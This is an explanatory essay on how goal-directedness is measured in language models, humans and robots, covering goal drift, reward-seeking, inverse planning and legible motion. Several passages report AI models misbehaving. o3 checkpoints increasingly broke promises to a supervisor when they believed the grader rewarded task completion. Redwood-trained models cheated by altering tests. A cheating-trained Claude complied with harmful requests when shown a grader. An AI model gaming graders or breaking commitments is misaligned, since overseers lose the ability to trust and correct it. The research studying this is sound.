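A language model can fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of random actions}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{result of random actions}}$$

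In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. To estimate its measuring ability, the researchers asked it to measure a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall the towers would be if it measured every block that accurately.

Suppose random pairs of blocks make towers of 15 cm on average, and a model could reach 18 cm if it measured as well as it is able to. If its towers average 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67. A model that is worse at measuring might be capable of only 16 cm, but it scores 1 if it reaches that height.

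The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most of them fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without doing so. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly general. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the scores don't describe current models.

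A model that has goals can still score low, since its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which competes with careful measuring. Habit can also produce a high score if a model has learned always to measure each block ten times. Everitt and colleagues noticed that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, so counting measurements can't separate persistence from mindless repetition.

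### A language model's map of its surroundings

A model may also choose poorly because it misunderstands its situation, so Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it moved towards a goal through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text before each move.

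It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. But its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers mirrored or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. A fixed preference for moving right, like the one the game-playing agent may have had, would have caused a change.

Adding a key made the model's behaviour more habit-like. When the model needed the key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually lead to progress in games. If so, the key acted as a cue that triggered a response even when the response served no purpose. The model could also have misjudged whether it needed the key.

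The researchers then used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The maps placed the model and its goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but were much less accurate about walls. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement could be chance, however, because on a fairly open grid two of the four directions often bring the agent closer to the goal.

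The model writes out its reasoning before it moves. A probe could identify the next move 41.5% of the time before this reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, but the map and sequences of five or more moves became harder to decode. Even before the reasoning, the probe predicted the next five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, which is much better than guessing but far from a detailed plan.

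Arghal and colleagues had less success than Bush and colleagues in changing behaviour by editing the network. Edits to single layers had no effect at the positions where their probes had worked. Editing all the layers at once changed the model's moves, but only at certain positions in the text. The maps and plans match what the model does, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses them.

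### Drifting away from an instruction

An agent may follow its instructions at first and later stop. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift by having four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. In some runs, the models then received emails and news articles that favoured profit, though none told them to change their goal.

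The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal. If a model invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. When given a plain statement of the goal, every model drifted under pressure, whether the goal was low emissions or high profit. Telling the models to pursue only that goal greatly reduced the drift.

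This stronger instruction was less effective in another version, where a model had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the models drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which began with 64 quarters of profit-seeking. Models also tended to keep high-emission stocks they should have sold, even when they had stopped buying new ones.

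Distance from the original instruction seems to explain only part of the drift, because most models drifted much less when the researchers replaced the profit phase with an equally long stretch of meaningless repetition. The researchers then kept the messages to the model but replaced its own replies with random strings. The more of these random replies the model's history contained, the worse it did afterwards. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A model that copies nonsense also can't use the trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal.

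Copying one's own past actions resembles the repetition-based habits in Miller and colleagues' model. But the language model's connections don't change during the simulation. The past actions are in the text it is reading, so a new conversation would remove their influence.

Copying may not fully explain the drift. When the researchers asked the models at the end what their goal was, those that had drifted more were more likely to describe one that differed from their instructions. They may have adopted the new goal or inferred it from the record of their own trades. All four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using this fairly simple simulation to compare newer ones.

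### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The models in these experiments received their goals in writing, but training can also give a model goals that nobody has written down. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. The model could learn to do what its developers want or to work out what the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, just as running right and seeking the coin do when the coin is at the end.

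In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models for reward-seeking by changing what the models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe these preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

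The researchers did not put this information in the model's instructions because the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test. They included both parties because models trained on documents about only one assumed that the other agreed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

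If $R_1$ is how often a model does something when it believes the grader favours it and the other party opposes it, and $R_2$ is how often it does the same thing when it believes the reverse, the gap is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithms make it possible to compare common and rare behaviours.

The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. By the formula, the gap grew from about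 0.7 to 4.2.

The grader's influence also grew in tests of harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the models sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. This increase was clear in some sets and uncertain in others. How the models ranked the other three against each other changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

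To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a particular party. The method identified the right party in nearly every case. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by changing the tests. Both favoured the grader more than the original models did, one by much more than the other.

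The method resembles a revaluation test. The researchers change what the agent knows, give it no chance to practise a new response, and see whether its behaviour changes. A fixed habit of keeping promises, or of using single quotation marks, should not depend on what the grader is supposed to like.

The comparison with devaluation experiments is imperfect, however. The researchers change only which action earns the grader's approval, and the approval itself may be as desirable to the model as before. The experiment is therefore closer to moving the food from one lever to the other. A true devaluation would make approval worthless and test whether the model stopped seeking it.

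Unlike devaluation away from the lever, training on the documents changes the same network connections that store the model's habits, so it could also affect behaviour directly. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents made promise-breaking less common, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

A null result is also hard to interpret. A rat that keeps pressing may have a habit, but a model that doesn't respond to the documents may just have failed to recall them during the task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, and their evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run. Still, habit alone can't easily explain the large gap in the late version. The model seems to have been goal-directed in the psychologist's sense, representing the grader's approval as an outcome and pursuing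 it. The test can't determine whether the model sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The presence of a grader may act as a cue. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but still refused harmful requests in ordinary conversation. It complied with some harmful requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The model could have been pursuing a high grade, or grading could have triggered behaviour it had learned on graded tasks. Varying what the model believes the grader rewards might distinguish these explanations.

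### How a trait spreads during training

These results raise the question of why training would favour one kind of behaviour over another when both earn the same reward. Redwood Research's behavioural selection model distinguishes behaviour triggered by a situation from behaviour that depends on expected consequences. In its example, training a robot to pick up trash might strengthen a circuit that makes grabbing more likely whenever trash is near, or a "motivation" that favours whatever the robot believes will lead to a certain result. This distinction is close to the one between habits and goals, and training can strengthen both kinds of behaviour at once.

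A trait can even spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

$$\Delta T=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar w}$$

where $s$ is 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $w$ is the factor by which training makes that output more or less common, and $\bar w$ is the average of $w$.

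Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly, if the trait is correlated with success. Suppose half of a model's attempts succeed, and it thinks about the grader in 30% of its successes and 10% of its failures, or 20% of attempts overall. If training makes successes 1.2 times as common and failures 0.8 times as common, the model will think about the grader in 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22% of attempts. The paper's simulation of a small policy kept the reward the same and varied only how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

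How common a trait is before reinforcement learning also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts changes in behaviour more accurately by combining a behaviour's starting frequency with the advantage that the reward function gives it. A related equation uses the initial variation in a model's rewards to predict how much its reward will increase. With one constant fitted to a single run, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in 318 runs. This is encouraging, but predicting gains in reward is easier than predicting a trait that the reward function doesn't measure.

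Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The variety of training tasks may be one source of such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to examine when training would favour reward-seeking. In the model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the tasks are varied enough.

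A rough calculation shows why. Suppose every rewarded episode multiplies the strength of the pattern behind it by 1.01. After 1,000 rewarded episodes in one environment, that pattern would be about 21,000 times as strong, whether it is a trick that works only there or a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If the episodes are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only 100 of them and becomes 2.7 times as strong, while the general strategy can benefit from all 1,000.

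Varied experience also favours planning in Daw and colleagues' model of the rat, because it leaves less data for each stored value. But in that model the experimenter decides in advance what counts as a reward. In a trained network, variety could make behaviour more flexible and also direct it towards the grader's approval. The increase in reward-seeking during o3's training fits this hypothesis, but Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the range of tasks, so their experiment doesn't test it.

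## How people infer goals from behaviour

Højmark and colleagues could identify a language model's goal by changing its beliefs about its grader. But someone watching a stranger cross a street, or a robot cross a room, can usually observe only the movements. According to one influential account in cognitive science, people work out which goal would have made those movements sensible.

### Planning in reverse

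This kind of reasoning is called inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe it with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

The last term is how likely the observer thought each goal was before seeing any actions. The term before it comes from a model of a planner that knows its surroundings and receives a small penalty for every step until it reaches its goal. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, so it usually takes the best step and sometimes a worse one. Researchers call this behaviour "noisily rational".

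Suppose an agent comes to a junction. Place A is two steps closer if it turns left, and place B is two steps closer if it turns right. If each step costs 1 and $\beta$ is 1.1, a planner turns left with probability 0.9 when its goal is A and 0.1 when its goal is B. If the agent turns left, an observer who had thought both goals equally likely should now give A a probability of 0.9.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals and a wall in the way. The animation stopped before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some displays the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to goal B. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought B less likely. When there was no gap, the same path gave them little evidence about whether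 the dot was heading for A or B.

A model in which the agent occasionally changes its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. But a simple rule, that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards, reached 0.96, so the high overall correlation is weak evidence for inverse planning. Displays in which the dot had gone round the wall despite the gap, and its latest steps suited A and B equally, are more useful. In these, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the simple rule makes them about equally likely.

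In another experiment, 23 people saw a dot take one or more routes to a goal and predicted its route from a new starting point. If the dot had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same square, people expected it to do so again. A model that allowed for intermediate goals correlated at 0.96 with their predictions, compared with 0.54 for the simple rule. This is good evidence that people consider whole paths. However, the instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, so the experiments show how people work out an agent's goal but don't test how they decide whether something has a goal at all.

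### From goals to reward functions

Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related engineering method, infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced an early version in 2000. Baker and colleagues' observers chose from a few possible goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually has to estimate how rewarding many states or actions are.

A robot that only copies a driver's actions may have no action to copy on a new road, but one that has learned what the driver cares about can plan its own route. According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, early methods for inferring preferences looked for a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, while most later ones assume that people are noisily rational, as inverse planning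 does.

Even an optimal agent's behaviour fits many reward functions. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as the scale of the rewards, and some disappears with more observation. For example, if someone always walks to the park past a café, they may want the café or just the shortest route, and watching them set off from somewhere else could show which.

The agent may also be wrong about its surroundings. Someone who walks to a closed shop probably wanted to buy something there. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models from cognitive science extend the standard method by estimating what the agent believes as well as what it wants.

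### When a habit makes the choice

Both methods assume that the agent chose its action because of its goal. Suppose instead that half of the turns at the junction come from a habit that goes left 95% of the time, whatever the agent wants. The chance of a left turn is then

$$P(\text{left}\mid A)=0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.95=0.925$$

$$P(\text{left}\mid B)=0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.95=0.525$$

With equal priors, the probability of A after a left turn is 0.925/(0.925 + 0.525), or about 0.64. An observer who ignores habit would estimate 0.9.

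Watching for longer may not help. If the agent switches between habit and planning at random, ten left turns in a row raise the probability of A above 0.99. But suppose the agent either always acts from habit at this junction or always plans there, and the observer thinks the two equally likely. Then the probability of A after ten left turns is only 0.61, slightly lower than after a single turn, because a habit would also produce a long run of identical turns.

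Changing the surroundings is more informative, as in a devaluation test. If A moves to the right, a planner should turn right whichever goal it has, so an agent that still turns left is probably acting from habit.

Making the planner noisier is a poor way to account for habits. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that the noisily rational model can account for random departures from the best action but leaves out other kinds of imperfect rationality. A habit produces the same error every time, so an observer who expects only random errors will eventually conclude that the agent wants whatever its habit leads to.

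### Do observers allow for habit?

In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) tested whether people take habits into account when predicting what someone will do. They varied conditions that make real habits stronger. In their first experiment, 264 people watched an agent take the shortest route home from work either twice or eight times. A shortcut then opened, and participants predicted which way the agent would go.

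Most people expected the agent to take the shortcut, including 94% of those who had seen two trips and 86% of those who had seen eight. The lower figure after eight trips is consistent with people inferring a habit, but they could also have concluded that the agent liked its usual route. Gershman and colleagues suspect that observers expect too much planning. They cite a study of virtual mazes in which most people, after nine repetitions, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. The comparison is rough because the routes were different.

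In the next two experiments, participants judged how likely a commuter called Bob was to miss the shortcut after 5 to 100 days of the same journey. When told that Bob might have formed a habit, they thought him more likely to miss it the longer he had been commuting, though their average estimate levelled off at around 50%. When the instructions left out the word "habit", the number of days made no significant difference. That version had only 33 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

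People were more inclined to expect a habit in a story about a door. A new employee learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doors at home opened clockwise and 41 if they opened anticlockwise, so in the second case people leaned slightly towards expecting him to turn the knob anticlockwise, even though he knew this would jam the door.

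Other versions varied the employee's state of mind. If he was used to turning knobs anticlockwise, the average prediction was 33 when he acted at once and 64 when he hesitated first. People also expected more mistakes when he was preoccupied with a meeting. These predictions are consistent with the research on time pressure and mental load. People blamed him less for trapping a colleague in the office if he had been following a habit.

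Gershman and colleagues conclude that people use the idea of habit without prompting. The door story only partly supports this, because telling participants how the man's doors at home work is a strong hint. Outside an experiment, an observer rarely knows what someone has practised. The experiments also don't show whether people think of habits as stored values or as repeated responses, since both would make the employee turn the knob the wrong way.

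### Models of imperfect planners

An observer can infer goals more accurately by assuming that the agent makes particular kinds of mistake, instead of assuming that it is a noisily rational planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 plus a multiple of its delay. If the delay is in days and the multiple is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55 now, so the agent prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

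In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the shop is closer to where she started, so her route makes more sense if she preferred the café and didn't foresee the temptation than if she wanted doughnuts all along. Beth, who has similar preferences but knows her own weakness, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

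The model calculates how well each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting explains the path. In one test, an agent chose doughnuts twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. A model that didn't account for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The model that did gave a 59% probability to a preference for the café, and 54% of 50 human judges also chose the café as the agent's preference. The judges were almost evenly split, so the result mainly shows that people don't simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

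*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that don't look far enough ahead. The agent searches for a limited time, carries out the resulting partial plan and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After every move, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it, and extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it.

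This method can identify a goal that the agent will never reach. In one maze, where each key opens a single door, an agent uses its first key to get closer to a blue gem without realising that it needs to collect two other keys. The observer still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. Earlier methods that assume the goal is always achievable can't explain such a failure.

Eight people judged ten paths of this kind, six of which included detours or failures. The method's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning with a noisily rational agent. When an agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, people changed their judgments about its goal, and the new method's inferences shifted too. The older method's inferences shifted too little, because it treated turning back as a few random steps. The sample was tiny, but the difference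 is large and has a clear explanation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the observer a fixed list of goals, usually three to five. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead lets the observer suggest goals based on what it has seen. For example, if someone stacking lettered blocks puts "i" on top of "n", the observer might suggest that they are spelling "pink", then check the idea with inverse planning.

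An agent's flaws can make its goal easier to identify. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards they value more, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer. The observer can learn from this only if it knows the person is overoptimistic.

### Goals and flaws that explain the same behaviour

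Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when the observer doesn't know how an agent's reasoning goes wrong. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which together produce a policy $\pi=p(R)$. A planner is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour, including habits and biases. The observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Alice's trip to the doughnut shop therefore has many explanations:

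| What Alice values | How she turns values into actions |
|---|---|
| The café more than doughnuts | Plans sensibly but gives in to nearby temptation |
| Nothing | Behaves this way whatever the rewards are |
| Every step she took, for its own sake | Always takes the most rewarding next step |
| Avoiding every step she took | Always takes the least rewarding next step |
| The reverse of everything in the first row | The first row's method, with all rewards reversed |

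All five predict Alice's behaviour equally well, and watching her in more situations wouldn't distinguish them. The problem remains even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. This matters in practice because an assistant that accepted the last row would try to keep Alice from what she most wants.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so the program for any pair that explains a policy can't be much shorter than the policy's own. The pairs in the middle three rows need programs only slightly longer than the policy's, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.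 The pair in the last row needs only the first row's program and an instruction to reverse the signs.

The remaining step is to show that the true explanation is longer than these. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture. They argue that a realistic account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate and for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person.

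This is the weakest step in the argument. The shortest way to describe everything a person would do might be to describe their actual desires and thought processes and derive the behaviour from them, so the true explanation could be the shortest. Under the usual mathematical preference for simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. But nobody knows whether human behaviour is most simply described in terms of desires, and no one can calculate these lengths for a real person. The more basic result doesn't depend on the conjecture: behaviour fits any reward function unless we assume something about the planner.

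### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observing behaviour alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions include ideas about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake.

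*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) proposes drawing such assumptions from research on the mind. Forward models predict what people will do given their preferences, and inverse models describe how people infer preferences from behaviour. The work on habits could contribute to both. An observer who knows that a driver has taken the same route for years, is in a hurry and is distracted has good reason to give less weight to where the car is heading when inferring the driver's goal.

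A program could also learn people's flaws from examples. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores this approach. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an early version starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to match an agent that makes systematic mistakes. This starting point is itself an assumption, but a fairly sensible one because it rules out planners that do the opposite of what the person wants.

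This reply works best when researchers have good evidence of what someone wants. In a laboratory, they can pay people for correct answers, assume that they want the money and measure how their choices fall short. But assumptions about what people want can be wrong even in a laboratory. In the snack experiments, for example, participants may have been collecting food for later.

Inferring goals is harder still when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Psychologists can describe the craving and predict the next cigarette, but an observer also has to decide whether the craving or the wish to quit better represents what the smoker wants. I think knowledge of human cognition can rule out the absurd explanations in the table and many of the others, but it won't settle such questions by itself.

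### Watching a robot learn

Observers may have more trouble inferring the goals of artificial agents, because their experience with people may not apply. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One moved around a room, cleaning up dirt and avoiding vases on its way to an exit. The other pushed a box of medicine across a table to a target. After each video, participants described the robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning.

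Most statements about goals fell into four groups. People mentioned outcomes, such as reaching the exit, and ways of performing the task, such as working quickly. They also thought that a robot might be trying to learn about its surroundings, though very few gave this answer by the last stage. Some people saw no goal, including one who wrote, "I'm not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind".

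That participant's answer was wrong in the engineer's sense, because the robot's reward function specified a goal throughout training, but reasonable in the psychologist's sense, because both robots used model-free learning.

By the same standard, the observers who saw a goal may have credited the robots with too much. Some explained the cleaning robot's decisions by their expected results, such as "Calculating the right path where the dirt is", but the robot used only stored values and didn't calculate a path. People also inferred goals that an agent didn't have. In an earlier study with nine participants, one thought that an agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function didn't include safety.

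The researchers told the 34 participants what each robot was for and how it earned rewards, then asked directly about its goals, so the answers can't show that people would have worked out the right goal by watching. People still described a model-free robot as a planner even though they knew its reward function.

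## Designing agents whose goals people can read

People who watched two simulated robots learn could tell which was improving faster at each stage, as Hilpert and colleagues also found. The observers were less reliable at judging how the robots chose their actions. Designers can help observers by making a robot's movements reveal its goal early, writing the goal in a form people can read, or keeping the robot's habits separate from its planning.

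### Predictable and legible motion

Suppose a robot reaches for the right-hand of two bottles that stand close together. A straight reach looks much the same for either bottle, so an observer can't tell until late which one the robot will pick up. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion, which an observer would expect if they already knew the goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. The two conflict here, because a straight reach is more predictable but a reach that swings out to the right is more legible.

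To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer does inverse planning and expects the robot to keep some cost $C$ low, such as distance. After the robot has followed a path $\xi$ from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the probability of each goal $G$ is

$$P(G\mid\xi)\propto\frac{e^{-C(\xi)-C^{*}(Q,G)}}{e^{-C^{*}(S,G)}}\,P(G)$$

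where $C^{*}$ is the lowest possible cost between two points. The robot looks for a path that keeps the probability of its true goal high, especially early on.

Suppose the bottles are 4 cm apart, each 10 cm from the robot's hand, and each centimetre of movement carries a penalty of 1. After moving 4 cm straight towards the right bottle, the hand is 6 cm from it and 6.5 cm from the left one, so the observer gives the right bottle a probability of about 0.62. If the hand swings out instead, it can pass through a point 5.9 cm from the right bottle and 7.4 cm from the left one. This raises the probability to 0.82 and makes the whole reach only about half a centimetre longer.

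Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test the two definitions with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants imagined how the character would reach its goal and then rated how well the video matched. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored zero for a wrong guess and more for a correct guess the earlier they made it. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between the two types of path was statistically significant, but path type explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

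People found the supposedly predictable path more predictable for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One person thought its hand was too big to fit between the objects, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A robot that minimises distance won't look predictable to people who expect it to minimise something else.

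Exaggeration also stops helping beyond a certain point. In an experiment with 297 people, legibility scores rose as the dot's path became more exaggerated, then levelled off. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a path, and they were more confident and accurate when it was moderately exaggerated than when it was direct or very exaggerated. The very exaggerated path also made them more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a legible path may depart from the expected one.

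Legible motion can also help people work with a robot. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) found that legible motion led to more fluent teamwork on a physical task than predictable motion did.

### Legible policies and plans

The same idea applies to agents that choose actions rather than paths. *Guess what I'm doing* (2022) gives an agent a larger "legible reward" for actions that are more likely under its true goal than under its other possible goals. With three possible goals, an action with a probability of 0.6 under all of them earns 0.6/1.8 = 1/3, while an action with a probability of 0.3 under the true goal and 0.1 under each of the others earns 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The agent therefore prefers the second action, even though an ordinary agent with the same goal would take the first more often.

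In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) used this method in simulated teams of two. In the first task, a leader knew the order in which the team had to collect six food items, and a follower had to infer the next item from the leader's movements. Neither could collect an item alone. In the second, two hunters had to surround seven fleeing prey in a set order.

Persiani and Hellström added legibility to a learning agent that had to walk through tunnels, staying on cells of one colour where possible and avoiding obstacles. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, describe the method, in which the agent keeps a copy of its own decision model to stand for the observer. It then adjusts the value of each action:

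$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\alpha\log P(\pi\mid s,a)$$

Here $P(\pi\mid s,a)$ is the probability the observer would assign to the agent's true policy after seeing the action, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight legibility gets. With a larger $\alpha$, the agent stays further from cells that would suit a different policy.

Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* applies a similar idea to whole plans. Their program generates up to 200 plans for a goal and picks the plan that best distinguishes that goal from three alternative goals. It can also penalize longer plans. They tested it on nine standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages.

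| Test | Gain in legibility | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Food collection, three largest grids | Follower identifies each item about 8 to 17 steps sooner | Team finishes sooner |
| Pursuit, smallest grid | Follower identifies the prey sooner | About 90 steps instead of 113 |
| Pursuit, largest grid | None | No clear difference |
| Tunnels, $\alpha=1$ | 1.6 times | Success falls from 99% to 95% |
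| Tunnels, $\alpha=5$ | 1.7 times | Success falls from 99% to 87% |
| Plans, no penalty for length | 1.54 times | Plans 2.09 times as long |
| Plans, small penalty | 1.16 times | Plans 1.36 times as long |
| Plans, larger penalty | 1.01 times | Hardly any change |

Legibility can thus be worth the extra effort when a partner needs the information, since a follower that knows the next item stops wasting steps. When nobody acts on the information, the agent makes that effort for no benefit. In the tunnels, most of the gain in legibility was already present at $\alpha = 1$, and raising $\alpha$ to 5 added little more but caused many more failures. The averages for plans hide large differences between tasks. With no penalty, legible plans for stacking blocks were about six times as long as the shortest ones, because the program could keep adding loops of actions that pointed to the goal. For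 detecting intrusions, the program found no plan more legible than the shortest when the observer saw every action, and gains of at most 17% when the observer missed some of them.

In all these tests, the observer was a program that inferred goals in much the way the agent assumed. *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) makes this explicit in a grid-world experiment, where the agent assumes the observer uses the agent's own action values. The gains are therefore closer to a best case than to what human observers would get.

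### Signalling something the observer needs to know

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested legibility by having 45 participants walk back and forth along a hallway while a wheeled robot came the other way. The robot signalled its destination, signalled which side it would pass on, or made no special effort to signal anything.

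Signalling the destination did not help. People and the robot settled on a comfortable passing distance only 0.08 seconds before their closest approach, compared with 0.28 seconds when the robot wasn't signalling. With the three methods that signalled a passing side, this happened 1.2 to 1.6 seconds before. People also rated the robot as more competent when it adapted its chosen side to their movements than when it signalled its destination. People can already tell that a robot in a hallway is heading for the other end, so they learn nothing new when it moves more clearly towards it.

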